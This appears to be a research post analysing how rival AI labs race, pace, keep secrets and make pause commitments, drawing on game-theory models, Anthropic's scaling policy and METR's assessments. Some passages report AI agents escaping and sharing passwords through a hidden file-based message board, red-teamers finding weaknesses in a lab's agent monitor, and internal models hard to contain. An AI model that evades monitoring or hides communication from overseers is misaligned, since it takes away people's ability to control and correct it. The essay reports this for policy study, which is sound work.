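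This is good evidence that a racing lab can refuse to release a finished model with only a short delay. It is weak evidence about pacing, since OpenAI evidently kept developing while it held back the release. Two months is also too short to distinguish a rival's response from plans it had made long before. The later release could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, or only that the new model passed the same tests. Even so, withholding a model that fails its tests looks like restraint that a lab can copy without being ready to stop. It removes a definite danger, and a brief delay gives rivals little chance to take the lead.

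The Chinese lab Moonshot went ahead with its release but changed the model's training data. In October 2026 the Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material about cyberattacks. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the safeguard removed about a sixth of the increase. On November 4 Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it.

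Publishing the weights weakens the safeguard, because other people can train the model further on the material Moonshot left out. Karnofsky raised a similar concern about stolen weights in 2023, writing that later improvements could make a widely available model more dangerous. Moonshot also can't withdraw the model if someone finds a new way to misuse it.

Still, a lab that plans to publish its weights has a stronger reason to filter its training data, because it has to rely mostly on what is in the model itself. A lab that keeps its weights private can also watch how customers use the model and block dangerous requests. Removing the material was therefore probably better than leaving it in, even though most of the new hacking ability remained. Removing it would do net harm only if it led Moonshot to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private, or led users and governments to treat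 the model as safe.

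## Secrecy between rival labs

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 without announcing its restraint to rivals or revealing methods that might have helped them catch up. A perfectly cautious lab would have announced the restraint and protected the methods, so it makes little sense to ask how secretive a lab should be in general.

### Four things to hide

A lab can hide its methods, its level of progress, its safety findings, and whether it has stopped.

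The ideal lab hides its methods to keep them from reckless developers. *Strategies for differential divulgation of key ideas in AI* notes a related effect of secrecy. If a very capable system requires a certain number of key ideas, and each team keeps its own private, the team that finds the most will have a head start. The ideal lab would use that time to work on safety. A racing lab may use it to get further ahead, in which case the same secrecy does less for safety, though it still keeps the methods from less careful developers.

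The ideal lab does reveal its safety findings. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers openness about safety measures plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations. Racing labs sometimes share such findings too. After OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, its staff described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. As Jack Clark recounts in *Import AI 468*, the agents had found a place on the company's systems where they could leave files, and they used it as a message board to share passwords and techniques. Other labs can now check whether their own agents have a similar channel. But a lab that shares a safety finding can still hide what it did in response, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also urged OpenAI to explain whether it had kept training the same model afterwards.

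The ideal lab also reveals whether it has stopped, since some rivals may be willing to stop only if it does.

It is harder to decide whether a lab should reveal its level of progress. News that a lab is far ahead might persuade others to give up the race, but news that it is only just ahead might make them race harder. A lab may also have selfish reasons to reveal its progress. The reasons listed in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) include showing strength and commitment, and getting risk-averse competitors to drop out.

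Sharing one of these four things can reveal another. To prove it has stopped, a lab may have to show what its computers are doing, which could reveal some of its methods. If a lab demonstrates a new ability, rivals learn that the ability is possible.

### When rivals know each other's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave an early formal answer to the question about progress. Each team in their model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

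A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
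|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first and third rows, knowing the rival's capability makes a disaster more likely. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, so it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams are more careful, so the winner is very reckless only when both teams are weak. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that their capabilities are close.

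The last row shows the reverse. With a low μ, even the strongest possible team accepts a one-third risk if it doesn't know how its rival is doing. If it knows it leads by 0.5 or more, it can choose complete safety. Public information can therefore be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners is an effective way to win.

The number of teams can affect the risk more than what the teams know. In the first row, when information is public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. This supports hiding methods, at least where that keeps other developers out of the race.

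Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but let luck play a part. In their version, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md))

where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m rises the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

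If luck matters more than this, public information is safer. When two states know they are close in the race, they take dangerous risks only because a little less safety would greatly improve their chances of winning. As luck becomes more important, cutting safety helps less, so both quickly become more careful. When information is private, their caution increases more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States, which turned out to be close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

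Secrecy can also make a race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

These cases make the effects plausible but are a poor test of the model. Sputnik went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, on a rocket designed as a missile, so the United States was responding to both a real demonstration and a bluff. In the missile race, accurate information would probably have been calming.

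Revealing progress looks most dangerous for AI labs when they are close together in the race and a small lead is likely to decide it, and safest when they are far apart or luck plays a large part. A lab may not be able to tell which situation it is in, because that depends partly on what its rivals are hiding.

### Stopping when rivals learn of it late

In both models, each side's capability is fixed in advance and it chooses its safety only once, so no side can see a rival stop and stop in response. Some lab leaders say they would stop if their rivals did. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

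Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes such coordination difficult. The paper came out in July, two months before their model of pacing. In the earlier paper, two firms develop at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. While at least one continues, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can occur at hazard rate λ. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

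Profits follow the same formula as in the pacing model, where α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. A firm that continues after its rival has stopped increases its profit at the rate α but faces a hazard rate λ of losing everything, so it prefers to stop once λ is above α. When the hazard has reached this level and each firm sees immediately what the other does, a firm can safely stop first because its rival will follow at once. Both firms therefore stop.

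Now suppose a firm doesn't learn immediately that its rival has stopped. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has recently stopped.

If each firm is certain that its rival is rational, faster news helps. In the example below, racing forever is a possible outcome when the average delay is above 15 units of time, but not when it is shorter. Each firm would still rather stop second, but when news is fast, the advantage of outlasting the other is too small to justify a long wait.

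The difficulty comes from adding doubt to delay. Each firm believes that its rival is rational with probability p and will otherwise never stop. Fudenberg and Koh express this trust as the odds ℓ = p/(1 − p). A rational firm then has three main alternatives to racing forever:

- *Stopping first.* It stops while its rival is still racing, and hopes that the rival is rational and will follow when the news arrives.
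- *Stopping together.* Both firms expect every rational firm to stop on a certain date, and it stops on that date without waiting for news.
- *Waiting to verify.* It expects a rational rival to stop on that date, but keeps racing itself until it hears that the rival really has.

### More openness, then no way to stop

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, where r is again the discount rate. One of the levels of trust they consider is ℓ = 0.09, which means that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. As multiples of the present rate of profit, the possible results are worth:

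| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/r = 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74 |
| It stops first and its rival follows on hearing the news | 0.74 + 9.26ω/(ω + 1.35) |
| Its rival has stopped, and it waits to verify this | 10(ω + 0.1)/(ω + 0.6) |

Stopping is a gamble on what the rival will do. If the rival never stops, a firm that stops gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. If the rival is rational and stops on the same date, the firm gets 10. Waiting to verify avoids the loss of 0.44, but it prolongs the danger until the news arrives, which reduces the payoff of 10 by 5/(ω + 0.6).

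Stopping together therefore works only if

ℓ × 5/(ω + 0.6) ≥ 0.44

The left side is the cost of waiting when the rival is rational, weighted by the odds that it is. At ℓ = 0.09, the condition holds when ω is below about 0.43. Stopping first has to be better than racing forever, which requires that

ℓ × [9.26ω/(ω + 1.35) − 0.44] ≥ 0.44

This holds when ω is above about 1.79. When ω is between 0.43 and 1.79, neither kind of stopping works. In every *equilibrium* (a pair of plans where neither firm could do better by changing only its own), both firms race until a disaster happens.

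A calculation for one news rate in each range shows how this happens. The values are averages over the two kinds of rival:

| News rate ω | Average delay | Stopping together | Waiting to verify | Stopping first | Both racing forever | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Stop together at once, or race forever |
| 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Only race forever |
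| 3 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 | One can gain by stopping first |

When news travels slowly, a firm that waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped has a 77% chance of suffering a disaster before it hears anything. It does better to stop on the expected date without confirmation. At a news rate of 1, that chance falls to 50%, and waiting becomes more attractive than stopping. But the rival makes the same calculation, so both firms wait for news of a stop that never happens, and the expected date no longer predicts when either will stop.

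Even faster news makes it worthwhile for a firm to stop first without an agreed date, because the firm can expect a rational rival to follow quickly. It doesn't bring back the joint stop, because it also makes waiting even more attractive.

The recovery is only partial at first. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms both race forever when the news rate is above 1.79. Just above that rate, the limit is close to 100%, so it rules out very little. It falls to about 66% at a news rate of 3 and to 30% when news is instant. These limits are for the worst equilibrium, and the actual chance may be much lower.

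This is a clear second-best result. Perfect openness would be part of the ideal, yet two firms in near-total secrecy can both stop, while the same firms can't if news travels moderately fast. Near-total secrecy doesn't guarantee this good outcome, because it also allows an equilibrium in which both firms race forever.

### How far the result reaches

With the other numbers unchanged, openness can do harm only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Below 5%, the firms race at any news rate, and between 5% and 7%, faster news can only help. Above 12%, there is always some kind of stopping that works. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the harmful range moves to between 34% and 42%, which may be closer to how much real labs trust each other.

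The harm from openness also depends on whether the firms are right about each other. If each has an 8% chance of being rational, the chance that both are is only 0.7%. At least one of them would then almost always have raced on whatever the news rate, so losing the chance of a joint stop does little harm. Openness does serious harm in this example mainly when both firms would be willing to stop but each badly underestimates the chance that the other would.

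None of the numbers is an estimate. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing, and the harmful range covers average delays from about seven months to a little over two years. The example also breaks one of the paper's stated conditions, that r must be greater than α − β. This probably doesn't matter, because the hazard is high enough to keep all the values finite without that condition.

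Assuming only two firms probably makes stopping look too easy, as it did in the pacing model. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for perfect observation extends to more firms, but they work out the effects of doubt only for two. If a lab has two rivals and gives each an independent 30% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that both are willing is only 9%.

Real labs can also start again after stopping. A lab that stopped and heard nothing for a long time could conclude that its rival was still racing and resume, so it would lose less by stopping. But a stop that can end next week gives other labs less reason to follow. Fudenberg and Koh remark that once firms can resume, the threat of resuming can keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped, or persuade them to stop earlier. In their September model, which lets firms pause and resume, a longer lag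 before rivals see new capabilities makes pacing harder. Openness doesn't backfire there, but the model leaves out any doubt about whether the rival is rational. Nobody seems to have solved a model that includes both that doubt and the ability to resume.

The assumption that news is never false is harder to defend. A lab could announce a stop and carry on in secret, and a rival that believed it would get the worst result in the table. Khrushchev's boast shows that governments have lied about their progress when others couldn't check. Labs would probably discount a mere announcement, so the relevant news rate is how quickly they get evidence they can verify. The cancellation of a release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's, would not count, since development can continue after it.

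Another assumption is that the danger ends when development does. If existing systems could still cause a disaster, a firm would stop only when continuing raised the hazard fast enough. The hazard in the example is constant, so without this assumption neither firm would ever stop, however open they were.

Clark sums up the lesson of *Racing to Ruin* as "trust, but verify", and compares the information-sharing and verification that labs would need with nuclear arms control. That is good advice if the labs already trust each other somewhat, or if verification is fast. But in the worked example, verification at a moderate speed undoes the joint stop. Labs in that position would do better to make a large improvement in verification than a small one.

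The model also includes two kinds of lab that might say they cannot stop. One would stop if it knew that its rival had, while the other would keep racing anyway. Openness about stopping doesn't help with the second kind, because it has no decision to stop that it could reveal. Anthropic's position that it can't follow its recommendations unilaterally is closer to the first kind. Such a lab may gain more by convincing rivals that it would stop if they did than by letting them see its decisions slightly sooner. In the worked example, raising each firm's belief that the other is rational from 8% to just over 12% removes the harmful range.

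## Partial disclosure to the public and to evaluators

To convince rivals that it would stop if they did, a lab has to show someone evidence, and some of the best evidence contains technical know-how. Records of how quickly a lab's training methods are improving help a safety researcher estimate how soon a more dangerous model will arrive, but they could also help a competitor build one. A lab that leaves these records out of its public reports withholds them from safety researchers as well as competitors.

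The ideal lab avoids most of this conflict. It shows inspectors everything and stops if they find a serious fault, so the public can do without the details. An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the lab's readiness to stop. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and inspectors with full access find such faults 80% of the time. The ideal lab fixes whatever they find, so the chance that a fault remains is 2%, and publishing the evidence wouldn't lower it. A racing lab might act on a private warning only half the time, which leaves the chance at 6%. If publishing the evidence led customers or governments to press the lab, and it then acted 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 2.8%.

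Publishing then lowers risk by 3.2 percentage points at the racing lab and not at all at the ideal one. This is the case in the two-trait formula where the interaction is positive and the racing lab should share more than the ideal lab does. Secrecy could still be right if publishing helped rivals enough to add more than 3.2 points of risk elsewhere. But a racing lab can't justify its secrecy by citing the ideal lab's. If it stays secret and has no inspectors, the full 10% risk remains.

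### What Anthropic may redact, and who decides

Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The company may redact material to obey the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. The list is open-ended, and intellectual property includes training methods and confidential business information, so the company can redact nearly anything that would help a rival. It has to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

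At least 200 employees see the full text of the report. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions, though they saw the full text until July. Outside reviewers get everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish what they like as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic asks them to comment on whether the redactions are justified and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement they have with the report.

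Outside review is mandatory only for reports that cover a "highly capable" model and are "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that elects some of the directors) can decide that a report meets this definition. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress.

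A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold therefore needs no outside review, and the company itself judges whether the model is below it. The 200 employees can object, however, if they think the public version hides too much. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. In practice, METR has reviewed several of the reports. Anthropic declared the threshold met in a November 2026 securities filing, so whether a report needs outside review now probably depends more on how heavily it is redacted.

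Another gap in the rules is that they cover only what a lab removes from a report, so a lab could comply fully by never including the sensitive evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarised the survey's results. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no specific redactions for the reviewers to comment on, and they did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence. METR (2026) still concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk.

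### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main test of partial disclosure so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

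METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so and to describe in general terms what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers.

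Mostly the benchmark scores remained. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers also learned that staff in informal polls estimated the boost to their own work at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Outsiders could not reach METR's conclusion from these figures without trusting METR.

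On the same day, METR criticised the account of automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put AI's effect on the company's research at "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

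A measurement of 1.97 is no different from 2, but a doubling is part of the threshold at which Anthropic's policy imposes further duties, including outside review of a significantly redacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

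### Did the redactions help?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he argued that the missing evidence had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic has doubled its pace, an account of where the gains came from and which obstacles remain could save a less careful rival months of work. METR saw the evidence and reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

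The case against the redactions is that they removed the evidence readers most needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the assessment that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration, and regrets that the redactions affect this point. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems that fully improve themselves may be less than a year away. Rivals can draw the same conclusion and race harder. The redactions may have protected Anthropic's methods, but they didn't hide its progress, and they left safety researchers unable to check an alarming conclusion.

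Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had described the problems such gaps cause in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works on these investigations at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own view. Competing labs learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because social and legal barriers make it hard to share detailed information in private. Outside scientists, who gain much less from speed than lab employees do, need the details to take part in setting standards. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the evaluator was careful or just friendly to the lab.

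Neither side's argument applies to everything Anthropic withheld. A description of a training method is useful to rivals but does little to help anyone judge risk. Anthropic could have published its view that the factor might exceed 2 without revealing any method. Publishing it would have given rivals some information about the company's progress, but Amodei was saying openly in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The argument about rivals therefore does little to excuse withholding that view.

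Another case is the division of computing power between safety work and capabilities. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Disclosing the split would help outsiders tell whether a lab was pacing or racing, and would reveal much less than disclosing a training method. An evaluator could also report it as a rough range.

A training method loses much of its commercial value once rivals have caught up, but the evidence is still useful for judging whether METR was right. A lab could therefore agree to remove the redactions after, say, a year, unless the evaluator thought the evidence was still dangerous. That wouldn't help anyone who has to decide now, but it would give both the lab and the evaluator a reason to be accurate.

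### Evaluators inside the labs

If the public can't see the evidence, the obvious remedy is to show it to more outsiders in private. In October 2026, Anthropic began to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to study the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. In November, OpenAI's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

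| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Control over publication | Can require narrow redactions, but can't veto a report | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Using several evaluators makes it harder for a lab to depend on a single friendly one, but each may see only part of the whole. Giving one team deep access lets it see more, at the risk that the lab will depend on a friendly team. Delaying disclosure can be harmless when a fault needs fixing before attackers hear of it. But if the pace of progress has doubled, a three-month delay covers as much progress as a six-month delay used to.

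Anthropic's new terms are better than its old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier arrangement that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they had seen only the internal version of the risk report. METR's acceleration team saw far more and could publish a much smaller share of what mattered. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because an evaluator who sees few secrets has few to remove. The acceleration study began two months before the October announcement, so it is an imperfect test of how narrow the new redactions will be.

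Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of them. METR also has too few staff for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority they have. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator. METR's own disclosures give the criticism some support. One member of the acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

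Evaluators without legal power can still find problems. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but that METR hasn't verified this. Fixing a monitor sets a lab back less than stopping development would, so a racing lab will often do it willingly. Evaluators' lack of authority matters most when following their advice would make the lab fall behind its competitors.

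Embedded evaluators could make matters worse if governments treated them as a reason not to appoint real supervisors, which is close to what Gyges fears. The evaluators could also leak confidential information. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI will be an attractive target. Working inside both would also let it compare the two labs and tell each whether the other was pacing, without passing on any methods.

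For a lab that won't promise to stop, the most useful addition would probably be giving evaluators the right to publish their overall conclusion and say how much it depends on hidden evidence. METR used such a right in its acceleration study. Readers couldn't check the estimate of a twofold speed-up, but they knew they couldn't, which is better than the false precision of "not yet by a factor of 2".

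### Models that never leave the lab

A lab can also withhold an entire model from the public. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

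The ideal lab would also withhold such a model, and it would stop using it for anything its safeguards couldn't handle. A racing lab has a strong reason to keep using the model for research, including research on its successor. Keeping the model private stops criminals from misusing it and customers from relying on it, but does much less to reduce the danger that it escapes, sabotages the lab's work or speeds up the race. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and METR had published a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025.

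Private use also makes the lab harder to monitor. Outside researchers can't test the model, and rivals may not learn how far ahead the lab is, which lengthens the detection lag that makes pacing fragile. Even METR's acceleration team worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed. But the model may have been in use for some time before Anthropic makes that determination.

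METR used a better starting point in its study, the date a model became available to most of the company's employees. If evaluators examined each model before that date, or soon after, a lab could not delay scrutiny by delaying release. Without such a rule, keeping a model internal is still better than releasing it when the main danger is misuse by the public. But when the main danger is the model's role in building the next one, keeping it internal removes much of the scrutiny while doing little to reduce the risk.

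### Announcing a weakness without the method

Withholding methods looks much better in the following case. On 5 December 2026, the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

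The people who most need to act here can do so without knowing the attack method. A bank, for example, can replace the vulnerable encryption with an alternative that already exists, but an attacker has to learn the method or rediscover it. Someone outside the companies has also checked the claim. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

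The argument for secrecy in this case also hardly depends on whether the labs are racing. Publishing an attack on widely used encryption would be dangerous even if both labs had stopped all development the day before. This kind of secrecy is nearly separable from readiness to stop, so a lab that copies only part of the ideal can adopt it with little risk of a second-best problem. Unlike the bank, METR's readers had to decide whether Anthropic's progress was dangerous, and they needed the hidden evidence to do so.

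The announcement has drawbacks. It names no algorithms, so network operators can't tell which of their systems to replace first. Attackers also now know that there is something to find. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times then reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A little more detail at the start might have prevented some alarm without helping attackers much.

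The secret also will not last indefinitely. If two labs found such weaknesses independently, others with similar models may find them too, and the companies' own switch could take until mid-2027. Meanwhile, the labs could privately tell the operators of the most important systems which algorithms to replace, and set a date for publishing the methods once most of those systems have switched. Independent cryptographers could then check the work and look for related flaws in the replacement standards.

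## Safety commitments that hold only until they become costly

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to replace their vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, and there is little reason to doubt them, because they give up little by switching. A promise to stop developing AI when safeguards fall behind is harder to believe, because competitors could overtake a lab that keeps it. The ideal lab would keep it anyway. If a racing lab makes the same promise and then breaks it, the world may end up worse off than if the lab had promised nothing.

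### How an unkept promise does harm

Professor Procrastinate's promise hurts the student because the student stops looking for another reviewer. A government can make the same mistake if it relies on a lab's promise to pause instead of passing a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards have fallen behind and the chance of a disaster is 10% if nobody acts. A law would cut it to 4%, while a pause by one lab would cut it only to 7%. Without a promise from the lab, the government has a 50% chance of passing the law in time, so the average risk is 7%. If the promise reassures legislators and lowers that chance to 30%, the average risk is 6.1% if the lab is certain to pause and 8.2% if it is certain not to. So the promise reduces risk only if the lab is more than about 57% likely to keep it.

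The harm comes entirely from legislators relaxing. If the chance of a law stays at 50%, even a very unreliable promise does no damage.

A lab that promises to stop without meaning it can also mislead its rivals. A more careful rival might stop first, which gives it the worst result in *Racing to Ruin*. A less careful rival might plan to overtake the lab during the expected pause.

The promise can also make the lab slower to declare that it has crossed the threshold for pausing, if the lab makes that decision itself. Suppose the lab loses 10 units if it is found to have crossed the threshold without declaring it. If declaring a crossing means extra safety work and a loss of 3, the lab does best to declare once it thinks a crossing is 30% likely. If declaring means a pause and a loss of 9, the lab does best to wait until it is 90% sure. This problem disappears if an independent evaluator makes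 the decision, so whether a promise to pause does good or harm may depend on who decides.

The evidence for these three effects is uneven. There is little direct evidence that promises delayed regulation, and some history suggests the opposite. GovAI recounts that after Anthropic published its policy in 2023, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators might have done more without the promises, but nobody can observe that. No rival is known to have slowed down because it trusted Anthropic's promise, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people relied on the company's promises when making important decisions. The effect on a lab's own judgement has the best support, because someone who worked on the policy has described it.

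### Anthropic's promise, version by version

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an *escape clause*, a term that lets a lab set a commitment aside under stated conditions. The clause grew wider over time:

| Version | If safeguards weren't ready | When Anthropic could relax its rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
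| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | No clause needed |

The 2023 example was narrow, involving a villain, an imminent catastrophe, and AI that would help to prevent it. The 2024 clause covered ordinary competition, since any rival with similar models and weaker safeguards could trigger it. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. But a pause would hurt Anthropic most in a close race, so from October 2024 the promise allowed an exception in the situation where Anthropic would be most tempted to break it.

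Few readers seem to have noticed the clause, because it was in a footnote. As late as May 2025, Anthropic summarised the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI thinks the company gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct it.

A smaller change shows how hard it is to judge such revisions from outside. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic put the standard into force that same month. Its reason was that the dangers in question came mostly from outsiders tricking the model into helping them rather than from the few employees able to steal it. That may well be right, but a lab that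 loosened a requirement because it couldn't meet it in time might have given the same reason.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the commitment to pause with a mix of company plans, industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports. Some old requirements became recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

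The new policy keeps something like the escape clause in its rules for risk reports, which makes it easier for Anthropic to go ahead but requires it to disclose more when it does. Anthropic may conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry and still go ahead, partly because its own *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what other developers create anyway, is small. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

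In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. In the July version, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which describes its attitude but hardly commits it to anything.

### Karnofsky's case against the old promise

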